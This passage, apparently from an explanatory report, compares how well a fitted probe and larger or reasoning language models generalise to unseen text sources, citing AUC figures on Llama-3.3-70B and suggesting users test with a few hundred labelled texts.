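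Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem of new sources. In a partial test on Llama-3.3-70B, Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.910 on unseen datasets, about the same as the 0.912 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The checks on class accuracy, wording and new sources also work when a model reasons before writing its answer, because they need only the final labels. None of the studies described here compares a fitted rule with the strongest reasoning models of 2026 on the same new texts. A user choosing between them can make that comparison with a few hundred labelled texts from the source in question.
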